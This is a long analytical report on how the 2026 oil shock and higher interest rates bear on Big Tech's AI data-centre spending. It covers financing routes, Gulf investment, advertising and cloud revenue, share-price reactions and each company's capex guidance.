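Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, argued in November that demand from AI was "largely beyond the Fed's reach". He said the Fed would have to push the rate-sensitive parts of the economy close to recession to offset it. EY's economists also described AI investment as largely insensitive to rates.

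Companies building AI data centres expect to earn much more from the investment than the loan costs them. If a hyperscaler expects a return of 15% on a campus, paying 6% instead of 5% for the money still leaves a wide margin. A household taking out a mortgage has no such return to offset a higher payment. The company may also fear losing customers to a rival if it waits for rates to fall.

This argument depends on AI revenue meeting the companies' expectations. If a hyperscaler cut its forecast return from 15% to 7%, the extra percentage point of interest would take half of the remaining margin. Higher rates would then worsen a problem caused by weak revenue.

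Lending conditions in 2026 support Donovan's view. Credit was generally available to large companies in June, and corporate bond sales were strong, partly because of AI. Fed officials noted that month that AI spending "showed no signs of slowing". In July, banks reported easier lending standards for the fourth quarter in a row.

One warning sign in the bond market was the hyperscalers' credit spreads, the interest they pay above the Treasury yield to compensate lenders for the risk that they won't repay. By late July these spreads had widened further compared with those of other financially strong companies, while corporate spreads as a whole remained very low. A general fear of expensive oil would probably have raised other companies' spreads too, so the amount the hyperscalers were borrowing is a more likely explanation.

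### When spending outgrew cash

Borrowing costs matter more in 2026 because the companies' own cash no longer covers their plans. Capital expenditure by the four companies and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh projected in September that it would exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, the five companies' combined operating cash flow.

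The four companies other than Oracle had combined free cash flow of $62.4 billion over the 12 months to September, according to Fitzgerald, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

Most of the fall came in the third quarter of 2026. The 12-month total was still $150.6 billion in June, so that quarter produced about $88 billion less than the same quarter of 2025. If the fourth quarter is also down about $88 billion from a year earlier, the total for calendar 2026 will be about negative $26 billion.

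The four companies' free cash flow fell mainly because of higher capex, not higher energy bills. Capex was about $96 billion higher in the third quarter than a year before, which is more than the whole fall in free cash flow. One-off payments also contributed. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, partly because it had bought inventory for sales of its own AI chips and paid a European Commission fine.

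Interest rates affect these companies even when they pay for data centres with their own cash, because that money could have earned interest elsewhere. But they don't need a lender's agreement to spend it. When they borrow, lenders can ask for higher rates or refuse, and a rise in Treasury yields increases the interest they have to pay on new debt.

The need for outside money will probably grow. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the American buildout will require about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or nearly $1.3 trillion a year. In October, however, Amazon's Andy Jassy said of his company's spending, "We can fund this plan".

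### Bonds, leases, joint ventures and private credit

Companies have several ways to raise this money, and each divides the risk differently.

| Source of money | Who owes the debt | Who pays if interest rates rise | Who loses if demand for computing falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler's own bonds | The hyperscaler | The hyperscaler, on new bonds | Its shareholders, then its bondholders |
| Lease from a developer | The developer | The developer, or the tenant if the rent is still open | The tenant until the lease ends, then the developer and its lenders |
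| Joint venture | Usually the venture | The partners, or the tenant through its rent | The tenant during the lease, then the partners and lenders |
| Private credit | A developer, a neocloud or a joint venture | The borrower, often within months | The borrower's owners, then investors in the lending fund |

Bonds are the simplest form of borrowing. A hyperscaler sells them to investors, owns whatever it builds with the money and must repay in full even if the data centre stands empty. Bondholders can be repaid from the whole company's earnings, including its advertising or software profits, so they face little risk from any one site.

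In a lease, a developer borrows to build and the hyperscaler pays rent. Lenders accept this because a large, creditworthy tenant has promised to pay for years. Their main worry is that the building may be hard to let if the tenant leaves when the lease ends, especially if newer chips need different power and cooling. Repayment of any remaining debt would then depend on the value of the site.

Joint ventures also split the ownership. Meta has a 20% share in data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. It is to invest $8.2 billion, and its partners and their lenders must provide the other $32.8 billion. Meta will start paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029.

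Such arrangements make Otto's warning harder to test, because a company could lower its capex by leasing sites it had planned to own, without building any less. They can also hide how much it has promised to pay. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet started and other obligations. Together, these total more than five times its planned capex for 2026. They cover many years and include energy and equipment as well as buildings, but they would make it hard for Alphabet to cut its spending quickly in response to a few months of high oil prices.

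Private credit means loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. The interest rate on these loans often moves with the Fed's, so borrowers soon pay more when the Fed raises rates. Pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals provide most of the money and bear the losses when borrowers default.

The private credit market weakened during 2026. Inflows to business development companies, a common type of private credit fund, slowed in the second quarter, and more investors asked for their money back. By July, investors' concerns were limiting new lending. Fed staff also warned that life insurers held large amounts of riskier assets that are hard to sell. Neither set of Fed minutes cites oil as a cause of these problems. The problems matter most to neoclouds and small developers, which cannot sell bonds as cheaply as a hyperscaler.

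Van Nieuwerburgh argues that moving data centres into separate companies shifts the risk without removing it. A project company can carry far more debt relative to its assets than a hyperscaler does. Suppose a project company buys a $10 billion data centre with $8 billion of loans and $2 billion from its owners. If the site is worth only $7 billion when the tenant leaves, the owners lose their $2 billion and the lenders lose $1 billion. If a hyperscaler owned the same site, it would bear the whole $3 billion loss and its lenders would lose nothing.

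Because many of these loans depend on the same few tenants, a setback at one hyperscaler could hurt many lenders at once. In October, Fed officials warned about rapid debt growth and opaque financing in AI investment, according to ActionForex's *Fed Minutes Signal More Rate Hikes as AI Fuels Inflation* (2026). An oil shock could add to the risk by keeping interest rates high when loans are due for renewal, but a fall in demand for AI would cause losses more directly.

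### Money from the Gulf

The war also threatened investment from the Gulf states, which does not depend on American interest rates. These states invest much of their oil and gas income through state-owned sovereign wealth funds. The funds of the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold more than $5 trillion, according to Epoch AI, and Gulf investments in AI reportedly total $300 billion.

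Jack Gold, a technology analyst, suggested in March that Gulf governments might reconsider their data centre investments because of the war nearby, according to Fierce Network's *Iran conflict puts global data centers at risk*, though he thought the effect might not last. TBPN Digest thought the money might go into oil and defence instead. Iran had struck Amazon and Oracle data centres in the region and threatened a large site under construction for OpenAI.

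The loss of oil income varied widely between countries. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates kept exporting about 60% of their pre-war volume through pipelines that avoid the strait, according to *Hormuz Crisis to Redraw Gulf Energy Investment Landscape* (Dourian, 2026). At April's average Brent price of $117 a barrel, 60% of the old volume would have earned about 5% more than the full volume did at January's $67. Saudi oil revenue in March was the highest since October 2022.

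Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and Iraq had no such pipelines and had to cut exports to very little within days. Qatar's government revenue fell 23.5% from a year earlier in the first quarter, though the closure affected only one month of the quarter. Qatar's energy minister estimated the cost of damage to the country's gas plants at up to $20 billion a year.

Even that is only about 3% of the estimated $689 billion in Qatar's wealth fund, and the finance minister said in April that the country could absorb the shock without drawing on the fund. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had said by 12 March that they did not plan to change their investment strategies. They said this in the second week of the war, when nobody knew how long the strait would stay closed, so it is weak evidence of what their funds did later.

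Domestic needs could still compete with AI for Gulf money. The IEA expected repairs to energy plants across the region to cost tens of billions of dollars and warned that they could reduce how much Gulf funds send abroad. The United Arab Emirates also announced $55 billion of new project awards for 2026 to 2028.

High prices made up for much of the lost volume later in the year. In October, Gulf oil exports were still 26% below their pre-war level, but Brent averaged $124 a barrel. If Gulf producers received prices close to Brent, the region's exports were worth about 37% more than the full pre-war volume would have been at January prices. Most of the gain went to countries that could still ship their oil, and the September attack on Saudi Arabia's pipeline showed how quickly they could lose that ability.

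Epoch AI judged that a long war would put Gulf funding at high risk, but called the money "significant, but not critical" for the AI buildout as a whole. It estimated the funding at tens of billions of dollars a year, while worldwide AI investment could soon exceed $1 trillion a year. If the Gulf supplied $50 billion of a $1 trillion total and stopped completely, investment would fall by 5%. Hyperscalers pay for most of the buildout and can draw on their own profits and a worldwide bond market.

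AI developers that depend on outside investors are more exposed. Epoch AI thought an interruption in Gulf investment could affect OpenAI and Anthropic in the near term, since both were reportedly preparing to go public and might raise billions of dollars from the region. In a leaked 2025 memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expressed reservations about enriching dictators but estimated that "easily $100B or more" was available in the Middle East.

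A shortage of Gulf money could still hurt the hyperscalers, because these AI developers rent much of their computing from them. A hyperscaler that has built or leased a data centre for a developer must keep paying for it even if the developer runs out of cash. Other large AI investors would probably replace some of the missing money, but they might ask for larger stakes in the developers in return.

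## Consumer spending, company earnings and share prices

The four companies still pay for most of their data centres with money from customers, so expensive oil could also slow AI spending by leaving those customers with less to spend. Otto raised this risk for both consumers and companies in March. Some of the four companies' businesses slowed in the third quarter of 2026, but mostly for reasons that had little to do with fuel. US share prices reached a record in October, the month when oil was most expensive.

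### From the petrol pump to the advertising auction

Suppose a household spends $60,000 a year, including $1,800 on gasoline. If gasoline prices rise by 37%, as they did in the year to October, driving the same amount costs about $670 more. Unless the household saves less or drives less, it has to cut its other spending by a little over 1%.

Shops and airlines then sell less and have less to spend on advertising. Google, Meta and Amazon sell much of their advertising by auction, so lower bids reduce the price of each advert. Showing the advert costs almost the same as before, so most of the lost revenue is also lost profit.

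Google Search brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter and Amazon's advertising business $19.6 billion. Meta's revenue, nearly all from advertising, was $56.3 billion in the first quarter. A 5% fall in all three would cost the companies about $7 billion a quarter, equal to about 3% of the $207 billion the four spent on capex in the third quarter. A deep recession would cost much more, and the companies had little cash to spare. In June, the Asia Group expected the five largest technology companies to spend about 90% of their operating cash flow on capex in 2026.

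Cloud computing has more protection because many customers sign contracts lasting years. At the end of June, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had $496 billion in signed contracts for services it had not yet delivered, according to VectorShift's transcript of Amazon's July earnings call. Jassy said on the call that customers were committing to most new AI capacity for at least five years. However, some of the largest commitments come from Anthropic and OpenAI, so this protection depends on those companies' ability to pay.

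If cloud demand fell, capex could quickly fall too. Amazon starts paying for a building about two years before servers go in, but it buys the servers only a few months before it needs them. "If the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital," Jassy said. Weak cloud demand would give Amazon a direct reason to stop buying servers, whereas a poor advertising quarter would only leave it with less cash to buy them. In July, however, Jassy expected Amazon to have too little capacity to meet demand in 2026, even with $220 billion of capex, and again in 2027, according to Fortune (2026).

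### Why Amazon is the most exposed to fuel

Amazon is the only one of the four that delivers goods on a large scale, and its retail business has thin profit margins. The table uses its second-quarter results to show what would happen if costs rose by 1% of sales in each part of the company.

| Part of Amazon | Sales, $ billion | Operating income, $ billion | Share of that income lost if costs rise by 1% of sales |
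|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 116.2 | 9.1 | 13% |
| International | 42.2 | 1.7 | 25% |
| AWS | 42.2 | 16.6 | 3% |

Amazon passed part of its fuel bill to the independent merchants who sell on its site. From 17 April it charged them a 3.5% fuel and logistics surcharge because of the war, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon slaps 3.5% fuel and logistics charge on sellers*. The percentage applies to the fee Amazon charges for storing and shipping an item, not to the item's price, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2026). The surcharge averages $0.17 per item, as Staley (2026) noted in *Amazon is hitting sellers with a fuel and logistics surcharge*. That is 0.7% of the price of a $25 purchase, an increase few shoppers would notice even if merchants passed on all of it.

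The surcharge did not cover the whole increase. In April, Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, said the company's second-quarter forecast allowed for higher transport costs from fuel, "partially offset" by the surcharge (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). He mentioned fuel again in July, along with a shortage of lorry drivers. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one of the four companies saying the war had raised its costs, but the increase was in diesel for delivery vehicles rather than power for data centres.

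Amazon reduced its fulfilment cost per item for the fourth year in a row despite higher fuel prices, partly by using more robots, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the October earnings call.

Amazon's second-quarter operating income included a gain of about $600 million, or 2% of the total, because contracts that secure its future electricity had become more valuable. Olsavsky did not explain the change, but a contract to buy power at a fixed price normally gains value when the expected market price rises. The gain is an accounting estimate and could reverse.

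Meta would suffer most from a general fall in advertising, since it has no large cloud business to make up the loss. The war did affect its user numbers, but not through energy prices. Wealth Professional's *What happened on Big Tech earnings night?* reports that Meta had fewer daily users in the first quarter than in the previous one, and that the company blamed internet disruption in Iran and restrictions on WhatsApp in Russia. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising but also has a fast-growing cloud business. Microsoft, which sells mainly to other companies and often by subscription, is probably the least exposed to petrol prices.

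### Slower advertising and faster cloud growth

If expensive energy had badly hurt Big Tech's customers, most of the companies' businesses should have slowed. Between the first and third quarters, advertising and retail slowed while cloud computing grew much faster.

| Growth from a year earlier | January to March 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search revenue | 19% | 12% |
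| Amazon advertising | 22% | 11% |
| Amazon total sales | 17% | 12% |
| AWS | 28% | 39% |
| Microsoft Azure | 40% | 48% |
| Google Cloud | 63% | 103% |

Much of Amazon's slowdown comes from the timing of Prime Day, its annual sale, which fell in the third quarter of 2025 but moved to the second quarter in most large countries in 2026. Amazon (2026) estimated that third-quarter sales growth would otherwise have been about four percentage points higher, at roughly 16%.

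Adding the second and third quarters together removes most of the distortion, because each year's total then includes one Prime Day. On that basis, Amazon's sales grew about 16%, slightly slower than in the first quarter. Its North American sales, which exclude the fast-growing cloud business, grew about 11%, so shoppers had not abandoned Amazon.

Amazon's advertising figures need the same adjustment. Advertising revenue grew 22% in the first quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Amazon said Prime Day and other short-term factors reduced third-quarter growth by about 8.5 percentage points, so the underlying rate was nearly 20%. It expects growth in the high teens in the fourth quarter, down from 22% a year earlier, according to *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* (Rijo, 2026).

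Some weakness remains after these adjustments. Amazon's results disappointed analysts even though they had already allowed for Prime Day, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Sales from Amazon's own online shops grew just 2%, the slowest growth in over three years. Expensive petrol may have contributed, although Amazon did not say so.

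Google's problem was different, and AI search is a much more likely main cause than fuel prices. The number of queries grew at its fastest annual rate in five years, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet’s Record Intraday Market-Value Loss Puts AI Mode Monetization in Focus* (2026). But Google earns less from a query in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, than from an ordinary search, as its chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, acknowledged. Advertisers who cut their bids because of weak sales would also reduce revenue per search, so the figures don't rule out some effect from fuel prices.

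Operating profits give little support to Otto's idea that analysts had left energy out of their forecasts. *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026) reports that Amazon's second-quarter revenue and operating income both beat the consensus compiled by Visible Alpha, Otto's firm. In the third quarter, Amazon's operating income was $28.1 billion, above the $26.5 billion maximum it had expected, and its operating margin was its highest ever.

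Amazon's third-quarter earnings per share were $1.89, below the $1.97 that analysts expected (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). The midpoint of its fourth-quarter sales forecast was about 0.3% below analysts' estimates. Both misses were small, given that Amazon's fuel costs had been high for seven months.

### What earlier oil shocks did to investment

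Economists have argued for decades about how much oil price rises harm the economy. Hamilton (1983), in *Oil and the Macroeconomy since World War II*, found that all but one of the American recessions since the war had followed a sharp rise in the price of crude, typically by about nine months. He found little evidence that earlier economic conditions had caused the price rises.

In *What Is an Oil Shock?* (2003), Hamilton argued that a price rise does most harm when it takes oil above its level of the past few years, rather than just reversing a recent fall. The 2026 rise meets that test, since it took oil to a four-year high. Good results up to September are not conclusive, because the usual nine-month delay, counted from the start of the war, runs to the end of November.

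Hamilton studied the whole economy, and AI spending is a small and unusual part of it. In *The Response of Business Fixed Investment to Changes in Energy Prices*, Edelstein and Kilian (2007) used several decades of American data to estimate how business investment alone changed after unexpected movements in energy prices. They separated oil, gas and coal producers from other businesses, which matters because oil companies drill more when oil is expensive. For the other businesses, the response was small and in most cases statistically indistinguishable from zero.

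That finding is evidence against a large direct effect of oil on AI spending, but it is an average over many companies. In 2026 four companies were making most of the AI spending decisions, based on sales they expected years later. Long contracts and a shortage of computing capacity should make them less sensitive to fuel prices than an ordinary manufacturer. But their plans depend heavily on investors' confidence in AI, and an average from earlier oil shocks would not reflect a sudden loss of that confidence.

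Forecasts made in the first days of the war were much gloomier than the research on investment. Bob McNally, a former White House energy adviser, called a long closure of the strait "a guaranteed global recession", as Bove (2026) reported in *The war in Iran could lead to a ‘guaranteed global recession’*. Analysts at Wood Mackenzie thought oil would have to reach about $200 a barrel to cause a crisis on the scale of the 1970s, because the world now depends much less on oil. The highest daily price in 2026 was $131.

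American consumers were still spending in the summer. A preliminary estimate suggested that consumer spending and companies' investment in AI had sped up economic growth, according to the Associated Press' *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). But in September incomes grew less than economists expected while inflation worsened, and households can't keep up their spending indefinitely under those conditions.

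### How a capex cut would spread

Otto's second link is from spending to share prices. When Microsoft buys a server, its capex becomes another company's revenue, so a cut would affect suppliers first. A 10% cut to the $635 billion planned for 2026 would reduce their sales by $63.5 billion. If the companies divided the cut in the same proportions as the cost of the one-gigawatt campus in the earlier example, makers of computing equipment would lose about $42 billion, builders $18 billion and suppliers of power equipment $3 billion.

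Suppliers' profits would fall faster than buyers' profits would rise, because suppliers record the whole sale at once while buyers spread the cost over years. We assume that for each dollar of lost sales, equipment makers lose 50 cents of profit and builders and power suppliers lose 10 cents. The figure for equipment makers is below Nvidia's gross margin of 70–75% because server assemblers earn far less.

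| Effect of a 10% capex cut on reported profit in the first full year | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Makers of computing equipment | −21 |
| Builders and suppliers of power equipment | −2 |
| The four hyperscalers, from lower yearly charges for equipment and buildings | +8 |
| All together | −15 |

The table leaves out whatever revenue the hyperscalers would have earned from the extra computers.

The effect on share prices depends mostly on how long investors expect the cut to last. Suppliers would lose about $18 billion of profit after tax at 20%. If investors thought the spending would return the next year, the total value of suppliers' shares might fall by little more than that. If they thought the spending was gone for good, and had been paying $25 for each dollar of annual profit, the shares would lose about $460 billion. Investors who had expected spending to keep growing would mark the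 shares down further.

Large technology companies also strongly influence the whole market, because indexes such as the S&P 500 weight each company by its market value. If AI companies made up 30% of an index and fell by 20%, the index would fall by 6% even if every other share price stayed the same. Investors usually call a fall of at least 10% a "correction". To cause one by themselves, these companies would have to lose a third of their value. The market-wide correction that Otto warned of would therefore require the selling to spread to other shares, for instance because investors feared a recession.

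Walter Todd of the investment firm Greenwood Capital similarly said in April that a pullback by the hyperscalers would probably bring "a very negative reaction" across AI shares. He was speaking only about AI companies, not the whole market.

### Whether investors would welcome a cut

The hyperscalers' shareholders might like lower spending. The companies would keep the $63.5 billion, which would be worth more as cash than in data centres that never earned back their cost. Noah Weisberger of BCA Research, an investment research firm, doubted in April that investors would give the companies more than another year to turn capex into sales.

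Two of the companies spent less than analysts expected in a quarter, but their share prices don't show clearly whether investors reward lower capex. Meta's capex for the first quarter was $19.8 billion, below the $27.6 billion that analysts had forecast. Its shares still fell about 7% after the results, because it had raised its capex guidance for the year and lost some users. Microsoft underspent in the third quarter after other companies delivered capacity late. Its shares rose about 4% in late trading (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), but they ended the next day down 0.2%. Azure's 48% growth alone may explain the initial rise.

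Investors appear to have judged spending by the sales that came with it.

| Company | Share price after April results | Share price after October results | Main news in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Up more than 6% | Down 12.6% | Slow growth in search revenue, negative free cash flow |
| Amazon | Up about 3% | Down about 7% | Weaker retail and advertising growth |
| Microsoft | Little changed | Down 0.2% | Fast cloud growth |
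| Meta | Down about 7% | Down about 10% | Negative free cash flow |

The April figures and Amazon's October figure are from after-hours trading just after the results. Alphabet's and Microsoft's October figures cover the next full day, and Meta's covers about a week.

Alphabet's shares rose in April, when its cloud revenue had grown 63%, but fell in October, even though cloud revenue had more than doubled. They fell because search grew 12%, less than the 15% investors had expected. Investors seem willing to accept enormous capex as long as the business that pays for it is healthy. A fuel shock that hurt advertising could therefore lower share prices without any company cutting its plans, which reverses the order of events in Otto's warning.

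### Shares from March to October

Enthusiasm for AI had carried world share indexes above their 2025 highs, but the rally lost momentum after the war began, Swift reported in March. American shares had more than recovered by October, when the S&P 500 set a record even though Brent averaged $124 that month and the ten-year Treasury yield passed 5.30%, its highest since 2002. Strong profits across many industries made the record possible, according to the Associated Press. Persistently expensive oil was clearly not enough to cause a general fall in share prices within seven months of the warning.

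AI shares were struggling more by then. Yields on bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, had soared, a sign that lenders saw more risk. According to Worland (2026), in *Clean Energy Has a Lot Riding on the AI Data Center Boom*, Meta hurt its own shares and those of other large technology companies when it reported negative free cash flow and said it might need to raise more money.

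On 29 October, Alphabet had its worst day since its shares began trading more than 20 years earlier. The company lost nearly $500 billion of market value, as Miller (2026) reported in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) put the combined loss of the four companies at $900 billion. The newspaper dates the whole loss to one Thursday, but Amazon published its results after the market closed that day and Meta had reported the week before, so the total probably covers several days.

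The S&P 500 fell only 0.3% that day, and four out of five of its shares rose. If Alphabet had a weight of 6%, its fall alone would have taken about 0.8% off the index, so the other companies together must have added roughly 0.5%. KLA, which makes equipment for chip factories, gained 5.5% after reporting better profits than analysts expected. Alphabet, one of the biggest spenders, had not cut its capex, so a supplier's shares could rise even as Alphabet's fell. A huge loss of market value at one AI company therefore need not spread, but that day's trading doesn't show what would happen if the spending itself stopped.

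Energy does not explain the fall either. Brent dropped 0.8% to $110.80 that day, and the ten-year yield fell from 5.05% to 4.94%. Shares in Norwegian Cruise Line, which burns a lot of fuel and depends on households having money for holidays, rose 13.4% after its passengers spent more on board than the company had expected. Business Standard attributed the sell-off to the threat to Google's search business, negative cash flow and doubts about the return on AI spending, and did not mention oil or electricity.

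The strongest connection to energy in October was indirect, through interest rates. The Associated Press reported that high borrowing costs were putting pressure on future data centre spending, and oil was one of several reasons borrowing had become expensive.

### An energy shock and an AI slump together

In June, the Asia Group argued that AI investment had protected financial markets from much of the war's economic damage, but that inflation from the war threatened that investment. A modest rise in borrowing costs could make investors reconsider hundreds of billions of dollars of projects on which construction had not begun. The economy would then lose AI investment as a source of growth while fuel prices were still high, and the losses would spread through pension funds and sovereign wealth funds that hold American technology shares.

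This is a more plausible route to a broad market fall than higher electricity bills, because it does not depend on energy being a large share of a data centre's cost. The Asia Group did not estimate how likely it is or how far shares might drop. By October, borrowing costs were well above their June level, which met the scenario's first condition, but Amazon was still planning to spend significantly more in 2027 than in 2026.

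## What the four companies spent and why their forecasts changed

Three of the four companies raised their 2026 spending forecasts after Otto's warning. Only Microsoft lowered its forecast, first because of an accounting change and then because suppliers were late. The combined forecast rose from about $640 billion at the start of the year to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. Part of the increase came from higher component prices, so the dollar increase overstates how much computing capacity the companies added to their plans.

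### Guidance after each set of results

| 2026 capex guidance, $ billion | January–February | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | – | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (outside estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Four together | about 640 | – | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The January, July and October columns come from Fitzgerald's scoreboard, and Alphabet and Microsoft gave their April figures on their results calls. Meta's April range is inferred from Axios' *Meta and Microsoft report ballooning AI expenses*, which reports that Meta raised the low end by $5 billion in July and kept the upper end. Amazon's forecast had moved to $220 billion by July.

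Measured by midpoints, about three-quarters of the year's increase came by April, when the combined forecast would have been $695 billion to $725 billion even with Amazon still at $200 billion. The companies announced that increase within a month of Otto's interview, when Brent was averaging $117 a barrel. The combined forecast fell only once, in October, when its upper end dropped by $5 billion.

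### Spending quarter by quarter

The four companies spent a little over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The last column of the table shows each company's October guidance minus its spending up to September.

| Capex in 2026, $ billion | January–March | April–June | July–September | Left for October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 46 | about 55 | 78.7 | about 41 |
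| Alphabet | 35.7 | 44.9 | 51.4 | 63–73 |
| Meta | 19.8 | 31.1 | 34.9 | 49–59 |
| Microsoft | 31.9 | 41.0 | 45.2 | about 52 |
| Four together | about 133 | about 172 | 210 | 205–225 |

Amazon's first two figures are calculated from its third-quarter growth rate and the four companies' total for the year to September.

The companies define capex differently. If Microsoft and Meta each signed a six-year finance lease on $6 billion of equipment, Microsoft would add the full $6 billion to capex in the quarter the lease began, while Meta would add only the principal as it repaid it, about $250 million a quarter. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) confirms that Meta used this method in its latest results. Alphabet's figure appears to cover only cash purchases, because subtracting it from operating cash flow gives exactly the free cash flow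 the company reports. Including only cash purchases in Microsoft's figure would lower the third-quarter total by almost $6 billion.

The definition of capex matters most for Amazon. Its $220 billion forecast is for cash capex, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figures include finance leases. Amazon's total for the year will probably exceed $220 billion on Fitzgerald's measure. Otherwise, the figures in the table would mean that Amazon cuts its spending almost in half in the final quarter, which seems unlikely for a company that says it is short of capacity.

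Alphabet and Meta have the opposite problem. Meta would have to spend at least 40% more in the fourth quarter than in the third to reach the low end of its forecast range. If it falls short, late deliveries would probably be the cause.

### Microsoft's two cuts

Microsoft's forecast fell by $20 billion in six months, which looks like the kind of retreat that Otto described. The explanation is less dramatic.

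Microsoft's $190 billion forecast covered calendar 2026, not its financial year. Amy Hood, the finance chief, gave the figure in April and said about $25 billion of it came from higher component prices, according to Microsoft's transcript (2026). She also cited stronger demand and expected capacity to remain short until at least the end of the year. A UBS analyst calculated that Microsoft would have to spend around $120 billion in the second half to meet the forecast. Hood said she felt "quite good" about getting the equipment in time.

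In July, Microsoft cut the forecast to about $175 billion because it now expects its data centres and offices to last 25 years instead of 15, which changes how it accounts for leases. American accountants commonly treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least three-quarters of the asset's life, though they apply other tests too. A 15-year lease covers all of a building expected to last 15 years, but only 60% of one expected to last 25. Many of Microsoft's future leases will therefore count as operating leases, which it leaves out of capex. Hood said the company's investment plans for calendar 2026 had otherwise not changed (Microsoft, 2026). The accounting change does not affect which buildings Microsoft will occupy or how much electricity it will use.

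The October cut, to $170 billion, reflected a real change in what Microsoft would receive in 2026. *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report from 金融界 that draws on Business Insider, explains that some contracts for computing on other companies' AI chips slipped into the second half of Microsoft's financial year, which is the first half of calendar 2027. Such a contract can count as a finance lease, in which case a delay from December to January moves its full value into the next calendar year's capex.

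Hood expected spending to accelerate once the late capacity arrived, so Microsoft had only postponed this spending. There are signs that the suppliers were at fault. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) cites Bloomberg and CNBC reports that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies. It also reports that IREN, one of these companies, had moved a target of more than $4 billion in annual revenue into 2027.

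A supplier can be late because it lacks chips, transformers or a grid connection, and Microsoft's stated reason does not distinguish between these. If a grid connection was missing, power would be a cause of the delay. But that would be a supply problem at one site, of a kind developers faced before the war, and would not support a warning about oil prices.

### Why the other three spent more

Alphabet's first increase was the 2026 revision most closely connected to energy. In April it raised both ends of its capex range by $5 billion to include investment related to Intersect, the power developer it had agreed in December 2025 to buy (Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026)). Intersect would give it more than 10.8 gigawatts of power capacity by 2028, according to *Alphabet’s Q3 revenue jumps 15.95% to $102.35B*. Concern about power therefore increased Alphabet's capex, but the oil shock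 cannot have prompted the deal, which the company signed more than two months before the war.

The second increase was three times as large. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, said in July that the company was adding $15 billion to meet demand. w.media's *AI infrastructure demand pushes Alphabet’s 2026 capex guidance to US$ 205 billion* (2026) notes that she did not say what the demand was for, though she probably meant computing capacity. In April, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that cloud revenue would have been higher if the company had been able to serve every customer.

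Amazon's extra $20 billion fits the same pattern. The company says most of its capex is for AWS, which was already short of capacity. Strong demand is the most likely reason for the increase, but Amazon also has to pay more for memory, which may have contributed.

Meta, by contrast, raised both ends of its range in April but only the low end in July and October. Companies often narrow their ranges as fewer months remain to forecast, so the later changes may be weak evidence of Meta's ambitions, though they are evidence against a cut. Axios reports that Justin Post, an analyst at Bank of America, had expected Meta to lower the upper end by $1 billion to $2 billion in July, after it announced 8,000 job cuts.

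### Where energy appears in the explanations

In April, Ashkenazi said that Alphabet's growing investment would raise depreciation and the cost of operating data centres, "such as energy", and that the company had discussed this before. She was describing the effect of larger operations, since more servers use more electricity even if the price stays the same. She did not link the increase to the war or to fuel prices.

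Alphabet's accounts for that quarter also suggest energy was a minor concern. Its cost of revenue, excluding payments to partners that send it traffic, rose 15% to $26 billion. Ashkenazi attributed the rise mainly to depreciation, YouTube content and employee pay.

When Hood explained Microsoft's capex forecasts in April and July, she spoke about components, demand and leases, and did not mention energy, fuel or electricity prices. In July, Mark Moerdler of Bernstein asked her how Microsoft would protect its margins from rising costs, but he meant hardware costs. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call, lists higher memory and storage costs and nothing on energy. It also notes that Microsoft made no specific comment on inflation or the wider economy, in a month when oil prices were at their highest.

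Amazon did blame fuel for higher costs, but those were the costs of delivering parcels, which are not capex.

A company has little reason to discuss power prices with investors if long contracts have fixed most of them, or if power is a small part of its costs. Microsoft didn't mention power prices when it explained a $20 billion change. People there may have worried about energy, but the omission shows that any such worry was too small to feature in the explanation.

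### Higher prices or more capacity

The table breaks down the change in the combined forecast between the start of the year and October, using the midpoint of each range.

| Part of the change | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Alphabet: Intersect | +5 |
| Alphabet: demand | +15 |
| Amazon | +20 |
| Meta | +15 |
| Microsoft: higher component prices | +25 |
| Microsoft: other increases up to April | +25 |
| Microsoft: leases no longer counted as capex | −15 |
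| Microsoft: late deliveries | −5 |
| All together | +85 |

The second Microsoft line is the least certain, because it partly measures how far the outside estimates were wrong.

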